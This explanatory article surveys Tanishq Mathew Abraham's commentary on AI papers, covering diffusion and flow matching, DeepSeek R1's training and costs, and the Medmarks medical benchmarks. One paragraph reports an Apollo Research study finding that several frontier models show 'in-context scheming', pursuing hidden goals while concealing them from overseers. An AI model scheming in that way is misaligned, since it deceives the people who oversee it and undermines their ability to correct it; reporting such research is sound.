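# Tanishq Mathew Abraham on AI research progress and reasoning models

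## Abraham's paper feed and his comments on diffusion models

Tanishq Mathew Abraham is a biomedical engineer who works on AI for medicine and posts new AI papers to social media, often within days of their release. He earned his doctorate in Richard Levenson's laboratory at the University of California, Davis. According to his GitHub profile, he used deep learning there to improve pathology images from slide-free microscopy, which photographs tissue without mounting thin slices of it on glass. He then became a research director at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He also oversaw the company's social media, according to The Org's *Tanishq Abraham*. He founded MedARC, an open online community for medical AI research that had more than 4,000 members by mid-2026. In February 2025, by MedARC's timeline, he and the neuroscientist Paul Scotti incorporated Sophont,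 a company that builds medical models and publishes their weights. Sophont's list of his papers includes work on generating chest X-rays and reconstructing images from brain scans, so he researches image generators as well as posting about them.

Much of his commentary concerns three kinds of model. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image, text or other data by removing the noise in steps. According to lecture notes from MIT, diffusion and the closely related method of flow matching underlie the best image, audio and video generation. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code.

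### What a post consists of

Abraham posts as @iScienceLuvr on X, and for a time he also kept a parallel account on Bluesky. A text-only copy of the Bluesky posts, without their dates, covers the winter of 2024–25. Most posts about a paper give its title, a link, and one or two sentences on the results, often in the paper's own words. For instance, when Abraham shared a paper on controlling how readily a language model refuses requests, he added only a sentence quoted from its abstract.

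He shared seventeen papers in this way between late November and January, and offered an opinion on three. He called a paper on image generators "very interesting", and said that a guide to flow matching "looks like a very good read" and that a tutorial on reinforcement learning "ought to be a good read". The wording of the last two comments suggests he hadn't read those papers yet. The other fourteen posts are evidence of little more than that he saw the paper and thought it worth sharing. Any claim of "SOTA" (state of the art, the best result so far) in those posts comes from the paper.

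Abraham occasionally explains how a method works. He wrote that in one method for reasoning without words, the model's last hidden state (the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a word) is fed directly back in as the next input. Readers can check explanations like this against the paper. A few of his posts give verdicts without arguments, and those are much harder to use.

The Bluesky record is also thin. Abraham complained that limits on post and video length would make it harder to "paper-post" there, and he told followers that Twitter would probably always be the fastest place to hear from him. He posted one of his blog announcements to Bluesky two weeks late because he forgot. A paper's absence from this record is therefore very weak evidence that he didn't share it.

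### Is flow matching the same thing as diffusion?

Abraham made his best technical remark in the record in December 2024, when he shared Lipman, Havasi and colleagues' *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024), a book-length tutorial from Meta's AI laboratory. He added that "Gaussian flow matching is equivalent to denoising diffusion." Many practitioners at the time treated the two as competitors, so the claim is worth checking, and a few lines of algebra are enough to check most of it.

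To train a diffusion model, engineers take a clean data point x₀ (an image, say), mix in noise ε drawn from a Gaussian or bell-curve distribution, and ask a network to guess the noise. The share of noise rises with a time variable t, from 0 for clean data to 1 for pure noise. In the simplest recipe the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε.

Flow matching can start from the same mixture, but the network now predicts the velocity, which is the direction and speed at which x_t moves as t increases. Differentiating the mixture with respect to t gives this velocity as ε − x₀.

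A noise prediction already contains this answer. Solving the mixture for the clean data gives x₀ = (x_t − tε)/(1 − t), and substituting that into ε − x₀ gives

velocity = (ε − x_t)/(1 − t).

For example, if the data is a single number, x₀ = 2, with noise ε = −1 and t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25. The direct formula gives a velocity of −1 − 2 = −3, and the conversion gives the same result, (−1 − 1.25)/0.75 = −3. Because t decreases during generation, stepping from t = 0.25 to t = 0 at this velocity adds 0.25 × 3 to 1.25, which returns the original 2.

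A given x_t could have come from many different x₀, so a real network learns an average over all the candidates. The equivalence still holds for trained models, as it does for a single worked pair, because the conversion from noise to velocity is linear in ε for a fixed x_t. The average velocity is therefore the same formula applied to the average noise.

The guide supports his claim. Lipman and colleagues show that training a diffusion model is the same as training one particular flow matching model. (They reverse the direction of time, with noise at 0 and data at 1, so the velocity above would be +3 in their notation.) A team at Google DeepMind had made the same argument about a week before Abraham's post. *Diffusion Meets Flow Matching*, a blog review by daemini, dates the first version of the team's work to 2 December 2024. The conference version is Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues' *Diffusion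 Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* (2025). It is unclear whether Abraham had this work in mind.

The full text of that post, also circulated as *diffusion flow* (2025), extends the result to sampling. It shows that DDIM, a standard deterministic method for drawing images from a diffusion model, takes the same steps as the usual flow matching sampler. The post also explains that flow matching's paths from noise to data generally curve, contrary to a common belief. They would be straight if the network's prediction were always a single possible image, but it is an average over many.

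The remaining differences between the two are engineering choices, and some matter a good deal because models that are equivalent in theory can have different strengths after training. Converting predicted noise to velocity divides by 1 − t, so at t = 0.9 an error in the noise becomes ten times larger in the velocity, and a hundred times larger after squaring. Training on squared velocity error therefore weights the noisiest examples far more heavily than training on squared noise error. Gao and colleagues regard this weighting as the most important part of the training loss.

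Abraham's remark also depends on two conditions. The noise has to be Gaussian, as he said, and training has to pair each image with noise at random, regardless of what the image is. He left out the second condition, which is fair for a one-sentence post, and his remark is correct for the standard case.

### Rivals to diffusion, and a way to train it in pieces

In the same days he shared a paper from Apple on a different kind of generator, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues' *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024). A normalizing flow is a network that one can run exactly in reverse. Forwards, it turns an image into Gaussian noise; backwards, it turns noise into an image. Because each step is invertible, the model can give every image an exact probability, which an ordinary diffusion model can only approximate. Training minimises

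½‖f(x)‖² − log|det(∂f/∂x)|,

where f is the network and x the image. The first term pulls each image's code towards zero, where Gaussian noise is densest. The second, which measures how much f stretches space around the image, stops the network from squashing all images onto the same spot.

That determinant usually takes the most computation. Apple's model, TarFlow, cuts the image into patches and shifts and rescales each one by amounts that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) computes only from the earlier patches. This makes the matrix of derivatives triangular, so its log-determinant is a simple sum. Successive layers process the patches in opposite orders, so that every patch eventually influences every other. Zhai and colleagues also found that they had to add Gaussian noise to the training images and remove it from the generated ones.

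Abraham's post credited TarFlow with a record on likelihood and, in a phrase taken from the paper's abstract, with "quality and diversity comparable to diffusion models". The likelihood record was real and large. TarFlow scored 2.99 bits per dimension on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, against 3.20 for the best earlier model, where a lower score means that the model assigns real images a higher probability. The claim about quality is weaker. The usual measure is Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is again better. At 64 pixels TarFlow scored 2.66, better than one of the three diffusion models in the comparison and worse than the other two, the best of which scored 1.55. At 128 pixels it scored 5.03, and all four diffusion models in that comparison did better, with scores from 1.94 to 3.52. In the body of the paper, Zhai and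 colleagues write of "approaching" recent diffusion models, which fits these results better than "comparable" does.

TarFlow has held up well as a pick, though. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, credits it with reviving attention to normalizing flows after interest had faded around 2021 and 2022. Normalizing flows also bear on the condition that Abraham's remark about flow matching left out. *The Coupling Within* (2026) uses them to decide which noise to pair with which image. With noise paired this way, flow matching no longer corresponds to ordinary diffusion training. If the pairing were perfect, the velocity would be exactly predictable and one step would be enough to generate an image.

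A month later he posted Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues' *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), the paper he called "very interesting". A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The generator produces an image in a single pass, while a diffusion model may need dozens or hundreds. GANs became less popular largely because training was unstable and generators tended to drop whole categories of image, a failure called mode collapse.

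Huang and colleagues changed the loss in two ways. The discriminator scores each fake relative to a real image instead of on its own, and a penalty keeps its slope small around both real and fake images. They tested this on a toy dataset with 1,000 kinds of image. With the penalty on real images only, training broke down. With both penalties, the model generated 693 of the 1,000 kinds using a classic GAN loss and all of them using the relative loss. They then took StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, removed ten of its special features and rebuilt it with modern components. On a dataset of faces, its FID went from 7.52 to 12.46 after the removals, to 11.65 with the new loss, and to 7.05 with the new architecture. Most of the gain in image quality therefore came from the architecture, which the new loss made stable enough to train.

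These results fit Abraham's summary, "simpler and more performant". It is less clear how R3GAN, the finished model, compares with diffusion. On 64-pixel ImageNet it scored 2.09, against 2.23 for EDM, a standard diffusion model that needed 79 passes per image. But Zhai and colleagues list the same EDM at 1.55 on that dataset, which would reverse the ranking. The two EDM scores probably differ because of sampling settings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that they did not test R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on large-scale text-to-image generation. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) adopts the design to synthesise embryo images, for which data are scarce.

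His other January share, *Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2025), from UC Berkeley and the company Luma AI, was about the cost of training. Large models normally need thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates over fast links. The researchers instead sorted the training images into clusters and trained a separate expert model on each, with no communication between the experts. During generation, a small router network estimates which cluster the noisy image belongs to and weights the experts' predictions accordingly. Using only the top expert reduces computation. Clustering by visual features worked much better than random assignment, presumably because an expert learns more from images that resemble one another. The experts together take up a lot of memory, so the researchers distilled them into one ordinary model by training it on their outputs.

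Abraham described it as training "with no communication between nodes", which is accurate for the training itself, though someone still has to sort the whole dataset first. *Paris* (2025), an open-weight image model, was trained this way and has eight experts of about 606 million parameters each, according to *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026). *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the method by mixing experts trained by diffusion with experts trained by flow matching. It converts every prediction into a velocity before combining them, which applies the equivalence Abraham had pointed to.

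### Diffusion for text

By 2026 Abraham was also sharing work on diffusion language models, including NVIDIA's TwoTower. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. This is slow, especially for reasoning models, which write long workings. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills in several at once. Its noise consists of blanked-out tokens rather than Gaussian numbers, so the velocity formula above does not apply. The flow matching guide covers a discrete version of the theory for such cases, and Abraham had pointed out that part in his 2024 post.

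In *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (2026), Reda, Kamalu and colleagues start with two copies of an existing open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. They freeze one copy, which reads the prompt and the text so far, and train the other to fill in blanks. The trained copy receives a block of sixteen blanks, predicts all of them in parallel, keeps the predictions with more than 80% confidence, and tries again on the rest. Once the block is complete, the frozen copy reads it and the next block begins.

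The resulting model kept 98.7% of the original's benchmark score and generated text 2.42 times as fast. General knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the original's, while code and mathematics scores fell slightly. Lower confidence thresholds made generation more than three times as fast but reduced quality further. The extra training was small compared with the 25 trillion tokens used to train the original model. Reda and colleagues report about 2.1 trillion additional tokens in the abstract but about 1.4 trillion in their training section.

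The model can fill in only a little text at once. When Reda and colleagues took a model trained on blocks of 16 and had it generate in blocks of 32, its score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems fell from about 90% to 62%. With blocks of 64, it fell to 2%. The model also tends to fill its blanks from left to right, though it doesn't have to. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from the autoregressive original, so the method may differ less from ordinary text generation than the word "diffusion" implies. It also requires keeping both copies in memory. The tests used base models, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well the approach would work on the long reasoning that a reasoning model produces.

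It is unclear whether two copies are necessary. In an early test, Reda and colleagues used a single set of weights for both jobs and lost roughly a quarter of the original's accuracy, compared with 6 to 11% with separate copies. Yet *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026), another NVIDIA project from about a month later, trains single models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters on both objectives together, after a long autoregressive stage. Differences in the starting model or the training recipe may explain the discrepancy.

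### Two one-line verdicts and a paper on scheming

Some time after the January shares, Abraham called a paper "so far the most important paper in AI of the year". The paper can't be identified, because whatever he attached is missing from the text-only copy. The post's position dates it to early 2025, before a quiet spell that he broke by asking whether anyone was still there. The technical report on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released that January, is the obvious guess because he soon wrote an essay about it, but other papers fit the dates equally well. His claim was modest, since "so far" covered only a few weeks or perhaps a couple of months.

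The other post reads, in full, "The AI winter has started", followed by a sad face. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, as happened in the 1970s and the late 1980s. Abraham posted this in early December 2024 without explanation, close to a complaint about Bluesky's length limits and a report that three well-known vision researchers had left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Within days he was sharing new records in image generation. Taken literally, the post would be a bold and badly wrong forecast, but it could be a joke or a reply to some piece of news, so it should not count for or against his record as a forecaster.

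Abraham shared safety research the same way he shared everything else. In December 2024 he posted *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research. Scheming here means that a model pursues a goal of its own while hiding this from the people overseeing it. His post consisted of the title, a link and a sentence from the abstract, which names five models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, as showing "in-context scheming capabilities". The finding concerns what models can do under test conditions, and Abraham did not say whether he found it alarming, overblown or expected. His Bluesky posts contain no statement of his own about AI risk, but he posted mostly on X, so this is weak evidence of what he thinks.

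## DeepSeek R1 and the essay "Debunking DeepSeek Delusions"

Abraham restarted his blog in early 2025 with the essay "Debunking DeepSeek Delusions", which he wrote during a stock market panic over DeepSeek R1. Unlike most of his posts about papers, it makes claims that later evidence can confirm or contradict.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The company hid most of the model's reasoning from users and did not publish the training recipe. DeepSeek, an AI lab that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, followed in late December with V3, a general-purpose competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), R1 performed about as well as o1, and researchers could download and examine it. A week later, shares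 in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%, wiping out roughly $600 billion in market value (Nusca, 2025). The usual explanation was that investors had learned good models needed far fewer chips than they had thought. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* disputes this, and the timing is a little odd, since V3 and its low reported cost had been public for a month.

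Abraham later wrote that the essay covers "5 main myths" he had seen online during the excitement. It probably dates from late January or the first half of February, because a link to it appears between items dated 28 January and 17 February in the forum thread *DeepSeek and other Chinese models news and discussions*. Tencent Technology, a Chinese news service, reported in some detail on two parts of the essay, which cover what DeepSeek had invented and what its models had cost. The English version of the article is a translation, so it is a better guide to his points than to his wording. The article is organised around five questions of its own, which are not Abraham's five myths.

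### How DeepSeek trained R1

According to Tencent Technology, Abraham picked out three innovations: a more efficient form of attention, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, and a way of keeping many chips busy at once. The reinforcement learning turned V3 into a reasoning model.

The method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known solution; for a coding problem, it runs the code on tests. Abraham called these "verifiable rewards", the usual term in the field. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

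advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four answers and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the words of the first and last answers more likely and those of the other two less likely. Other terms in the formula discourage large changes in a single update and large departures from the starting model.

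The division matters most on hard problems. If only one answer in sixteen is right, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +3.9, while each wrong one gets only −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

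The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an answer will score, and compares each answer's score with that prediction. The critic is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces it with the group's average score, which saves memory but requires several answers to every problem. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) also lists GRPO among the main reasons for DeepSeek's success. Abraham said GRPO was more efficient than PPO and performed better. The memory saving follows from the design, but R1's results alone can't show that GRPO performs better, because a good PPO run on the same model might have done as well.

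DeepSeek first applied this to V3's base model without giving it any worked examples. On AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition problems for American high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 71%, according to DeepSeek's January 2025 report. But the model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then ran the reinforcement learning. They collected good answers from the resulting model, trained on those together with examples of ordinary writing and question answering, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. R1 scored 79.8% on the same problems and o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of much less than one problem out of thirty.

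R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for almost anyone to run at home. DeepSeek therefore distilled it into six smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples written by its own models, most of them reasoning problems solved by R1's method. The six ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and started from open-weight models by Alibaba and Meta. The Recursive considered these distilled versions more practical for most uses than R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead ran reinforcement learning directly on a model of the same size, it reached only 47%. At that scale, distillation from a stronger model was clearly better than reinforcement learning alone, at least for the amount of training DeepSeek tried.

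The other two innovations Abraham describes belong to V3. As a language model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token so that it can refer back to them, and over a long chain of reasoning these numbers fill up a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, this version takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that means 7 gigabytes instead of 33 or 52. The third innovation, DualPipe, schedules the work so that a chip computes on one part of the data while it exchanges another part with other chips. This was especially useful to DeepSeek because its H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, had slower connections to one another.

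Abraham chose well, though only DualPipe was new that winter. R1's success came partly from GRPO and DeepSeek's attention method, which the company had published months earlier in 2024 papers that attracted much less notice.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's V3 report counts about 2.788 million hours of work on H800 chips and prices them at $2 an hour, roughly what it would cost to rent them:

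2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

On a cluster of 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days. The figure covers V3's final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and hardware purchases. It came out before R1, so it can't include R1's reinforcement learning.

Many commentators missed this. Princeton CITP's *It Wasn’t Me* says DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 for $5.6 million. A CBS story copied into weatheriscool's thread compared a development cost of $6 million with the roughly $1 trillion that American companies were on course to invest in AI over several years. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* objects to such comparisons because they compare the cost of using some chips for a few weeks with the price of whole data centres, which companies also need to run their trained models.

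According to Tencent Technology, Abraham correctly explained that the cost figure came from the V3 paper and that R1's extra training might have added only a few hundred thousand dollars. He considered the figure credible for the training run it described. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, and Abraham pointed out that the cost depends on the smaller number.

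A rough calculation supports him. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 330 trillion per second for each chip over the reported hours. An H800's theoretical peak is nearly 2,000 trillion per second in the low-precision format that DeepSeek mostly used, so the claim requires only about a sixth of that speed. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, each chip would have needed to run at about three times its peak. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also found DeepSeek's use of its chips unspectacular and suggested that the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

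Abraham also thought the run probably cost less than $5.6 million, since that figure uses market prices and chips are usually cheaper in bulk. This is plausible, but the hourly cost of owning chips also depends on how much they are used. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. According to Tencent Technology, SemiAnalysis put the cost of buying and operating 60,000 chips for four years at $2.573 billion. If the chips were always in use, that would be about $1.22 per chip per hour, and V3's final run would have cost about $3.4 million. If they were in use less than about 61% of the time, owning them would cost more than renting at $2 an hour. These numbers are rough, because the estimate covers a mixture of chip types and nobody outside DeepSeek knows exactly how many it has.

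The argument over omitted costs is harder to settle with arithmetic. Fortune (2025) quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who accepted that R1 was faster and cheaper to run than o1 but called the $6 million price tag wildly misleading because it left out earlier research. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had spent "well over $500 million on GPUs", the processors on which AI models run, over its history, as reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*. Patel also called the training run itself very efficient.

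Abraham acknowledged that the $5.6 million figure left out experiments and salaries, but he thought it extremely unfair to use those omissions to dismiss DeepSeek's efficiency, because other AI companies don't usually count salaries in a model's cost either. He and Baker agree on almost every fact but disagree about what the figure is for. A company could reasonably budget about that much for computing to repeat V3's final run with the published recipe, but it would need far more if it had to discover the recipe itself. Abraham's defence works for comparing one final run with another, which is a fair measure of efficiency. It doesn't support investors' inference that a newcomer could now build a leading model from scratch for a few million dollars, and nothing in Tencent's account suggests he thought it did.

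Abraham's estimate that R1's own training cost "a few hundred thousand dollars" was right. More than seven months later, in September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, in which DeepSeek gave the cost as $294,000. At $2 an hour, this is 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had used. Adding the cost of V3's training gives about $5.87 million, the total that AllMind AI reports.

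The *Nature* figure caused the same confusion again. TechSpot's headline, *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, suggests that DeepSeek built the whole model for that sum, and one reader commented below the article that the disclosure was a lie. The figure is believable once V3's training is counted separately, as Abraham had explained for the larger figure.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

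Soon after Nvidia's fall, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to Princeton CITP, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had collected large numbers of GPT-4o's answers and trained on them. President Trump's AI adviser made a similar charge, but neither had disclosed specific evidence, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said DeepSeek seemed to have relied on Western models but gave no specifics.

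Tencent Technology defends DeepSeek with two arguments that it does not attribute to Abraham. The first is that distillation in the traditional sense requires the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, which OpenAI doesn't release for ChatGPT. This is a weak defence, because distillation also works on plain text, and DeepSeek made its own six small models that way. The second, better argument is that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could hardly have copied it. But this applies only to the reasoning stage. A lab could still have used ordinary GPT-4o answers to train the base model, and that is the model OpenAI named in its accusation.

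During the *Nature* review, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that V3 had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text from other companies' models. This makes the original charge difficult to prove from behaviour alone, because a model trained on a lot of ChatGPT text from the open web may sound like ChatGPT even if nobody set out to copy it.

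Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's American competitors, made a more specific accusation in 2026. According to *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern's website, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts to DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The total covers all three companies, so it gives little indication of DeepSeek's share. The accusation also concerns the copying of Anthropic's models, so it neither proves nor disproves OpenAI's allegation about V3 and R1.

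### Amodei's reading, and what came next

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a competing interpretation, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so a model as cheap as V3 was roughly what one should expect. He considered V3 a real engineering achievement but found R1 much less interesting, because it mostly reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1. He also argued that American limits on chip exports mattered more than before, since companies would spend any savings on stronger models.

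The trend he described fits V3 fairly well. Meta released Llama 3 70B about eight months before V3, and if the computation needed falls fourfold a year, it should fall by a factor of about 2.5 in that time. Epoch AI found that the Llama model had taken about twice as much computation as V3 and still performed significantly worse, and attributed the difference to algorithmic progress. This is consistent with Abraham's account, because the techniques he listed are examples of that progress.

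The two men differ over R1. Abraham counted its reinforcement learning among DeepSeek's main innovations, while Amodei saw R1 as a repeat of OpenAI's o1. Amodei was right that OpenAI did this first, but OpenAI had not published its method. DeepSeek showed other researchers a simple method that worked and gave them the model to study. That was more useful to anyone outside a few large companies, so Abraham's reading is better on this point. Both men had a stake in the question. Amodei's company sells access to closed models and supports export controls, and Abraham was about to start Sophont, which he soon advertised as "a DeepSeek for medical AI".

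Later spending did not support the fear that had driven the market, that efficient models would leave the world with too many chips. On the day of the crash, Fortune (2025) had raised the opposite possibility, citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. If the computation needed per answer falls tenfold and people ask for twenty times as many answers, total demand doubles. Reasoning models also increase demand because they write much more for each question. Two weeks after the crash, Fortune reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was keeping to its plan to invest $75 billion in 2025, and Alphabet later raised that figure to more than $90 billion. Other factors also drove that spending, so it doesn't prove the paradox, but it shows that cheaper training had not made large investments pointless. Tencent Technology also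 argued in its own article that more computation still gave better results, but it did not credit the point to Abraham.

DeepSeek kept releasing open-weight models and lowering its prices. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of AI research tools, dates the preview of V4 to 24 April 2026. The programmer Simon Willison thought a later V4 model, V4-Flash-0731, might be the best value then available. It has 304 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as R1, and cost $0.27 per million output tokens, about an eighth of R1's original price of $2.19. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion parameters. These releases make it hard to dismiss R1 as a lucky result. However, the prices are poor evidence of what the models cost to train, because they include whatever margin or loss the company chooses.

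Abraham announced the essay on Bluesky a few weeks after publishing it, writing that it "may be a little less relevant now", probably because the panic had passed. His explanation of the costs was still useful that September, when the $294,000 figure appeared and people again mistook the cost of one stage of training for the cost of a whole model.

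## Reasoning models in medicine and the Medmarks tests

A few weeks after the DeepSeek essay, Abraham published another, "LLMs in medicine: evaluations, advances, and the future". He introduced it on Bluesky as a short post on how researchers evaluate language models for medicine and what comes next ("spoiler: it's reasoning!"). The forecast has no date or number, but it implies a testable prediction that a model trained to reason should do better on medical tasks than a similar model that answers directly.

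He had some evidence for this. *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on data from 37 medical datasets, including new questions based on quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*. It concluded that better reasoning "may (significantly) benefit" a model's understanding of medical instructions.

Abraham helped build the main test of the forecast, *Medmarks*, in which Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. He is the last-listed author, credited with guidance, support and work on the manuscript, so he shares the paper's arguments with his co-authors. An earlier version, Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, came out in late 2025 and also lists him last. It explains that reasoning should help because a model that writes out its working can explore several answers and correct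 itself before committing to one. According to MedARC, OpenAI cited Medmarks as an outside evaluation when it announced ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026.

### What is wrong with exam questions

Most medical tests for language models come from exams. MedQA, the best known, uses multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exams. Warner and colleagues complain that the leading models have largely mastered such tests, so the tests no longer separate good models from very good ones. They also say the questions don't resemble clinical work much.

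A more specific problem for a forecast about reasoning is that MedQA and similar tests mix questions that need several steps of reasoning with questions that need only a remembered fact, as Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning or Knowledge*. A model can raise its total score by memorising more, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

Some questions lack the information needed to answer them, so a model that gets them right has either guessed or seen the answer before. A practising physician who reviewed samples for Medmarks found a MedQA question about a photograph of a woman's nails, with no photograph, and another that depends on a missing heart tracing. One question in MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams, offers the answers "A", "B", "C" and "D" with no text beside them.

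The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a test for pattern matching. Researchers led by Suhana Bedi took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the only right choice in 68 of them. A model that relies on familiar wording may pick a wrong option instead of working out that the original answer is missing. The researchers concluded that the models they tested weren't ready for clinical work.

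### From a question to a Medmarks score

Medmarks has two parts. The verifiable part consists of tasks with a definite answer, such as exam questions, medical codes and calculations. The open-ended part includes answering patients' questions, finding errors in clinical notes, writing up consultations and interviewing a simulated patient.

MedCalc-Bench, a set of 1,100 calculation problems, shows how the first kind works. Suppose that a note (invented here) describes a woman of 60 who weighs 72 kg and has 1.6 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, and the question asks for her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function. The standard Cockcroft–Gault formula gives

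(140 − 60) × 72 / (72 × 1.6) × 0.85 = 42.5 ml per minute,

where 0.85 is the correction for women. A program accepts decimal answers within 5%, which here means from about 40.4 to 44.6. A model that forgets the correction answers 50 and gets no credit, however good the rest of its working was. The average score across all models was 0.439. Giving models a calculator helped some a great deal and made others worse. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got the right result from its tool and then submitted a different one thirteen times.

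Medmarks uses other language models to judge open-ended answers, usually two per task. For one set of exam questions with free-text answers, each judge checks whether the answer makes the same central claim as the reference, includes the necessary details, adds anything that could change the verdict, or contains a serious error. Warner and colleagues chose the judges partly through blind comparisons by human volunteers.

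They then combine the results into a win rate. On each benchmark, a model earns 1 point for every model it beats and 0.5 for every tie, and its score is the total divided by the number of opponents. With 70 opponents, a model that beats 42, ties with 2 and loses to 26 gets 43/70, or about 0.61. The overall average weights each benchmark by the logarithm of its number of questions, so HEAD-QA, with 12,800 questions, counts only about twice as much as M-ARC, with 100.

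The published win rates are closer together than the formula above would suggest. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, has 0.663, and Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest, has 0.321. A leading model should score much nearer to 1, because it should beat the smallest models on almost every benchmark. Comparing models question by question, with a tie whenever both are right, would bring the win rates closer together, so the leaderboard may have used a similar method. A win rate of 0.66 doesn't mean that 66% of answers were correct, and it can change when other models are added.

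### Did reasoning help?

Three families of open-weight models come in both a reasoning version and an "instruct" version, which answers more directly. The table shows each version's win rate on the verifiable tasks and the estimated cost of running them all, at $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

| Model | Instruct | Reasoning | Cost, instruct | Cost, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.532 | 0.559 | $29 | $58 |
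| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 0.569 | 0.589 | $37 | $155 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.456 | 0.507 | $19 | $164 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.476 | 0.481 | $25 | $15 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.444 | 0.438 | $18 | $9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.393 | 0.374 | $13 | $9 |

Reasoning helped the Qwen and Olmo models but did little or nothing for Ministral. Warner and colleagues list several possible causes, including poor training, but don't settle on one. The Ministral reasoning models were cheaper to run than their instruct versions, so another possible cause is that they wrote little extra reasoning.

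OpenAI's gpt-oss models provide a cleaner test, because a user can set the same model to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored 0.552, 0.577 and 0.587 at the three settings, and the smaller one scored 0.482, 0.520 and 0.536. For the larger model, moving from low to medium effort raised the cost from $5 to $11. Moving from medium to high raised it to $78 and added less than half as much to the score.

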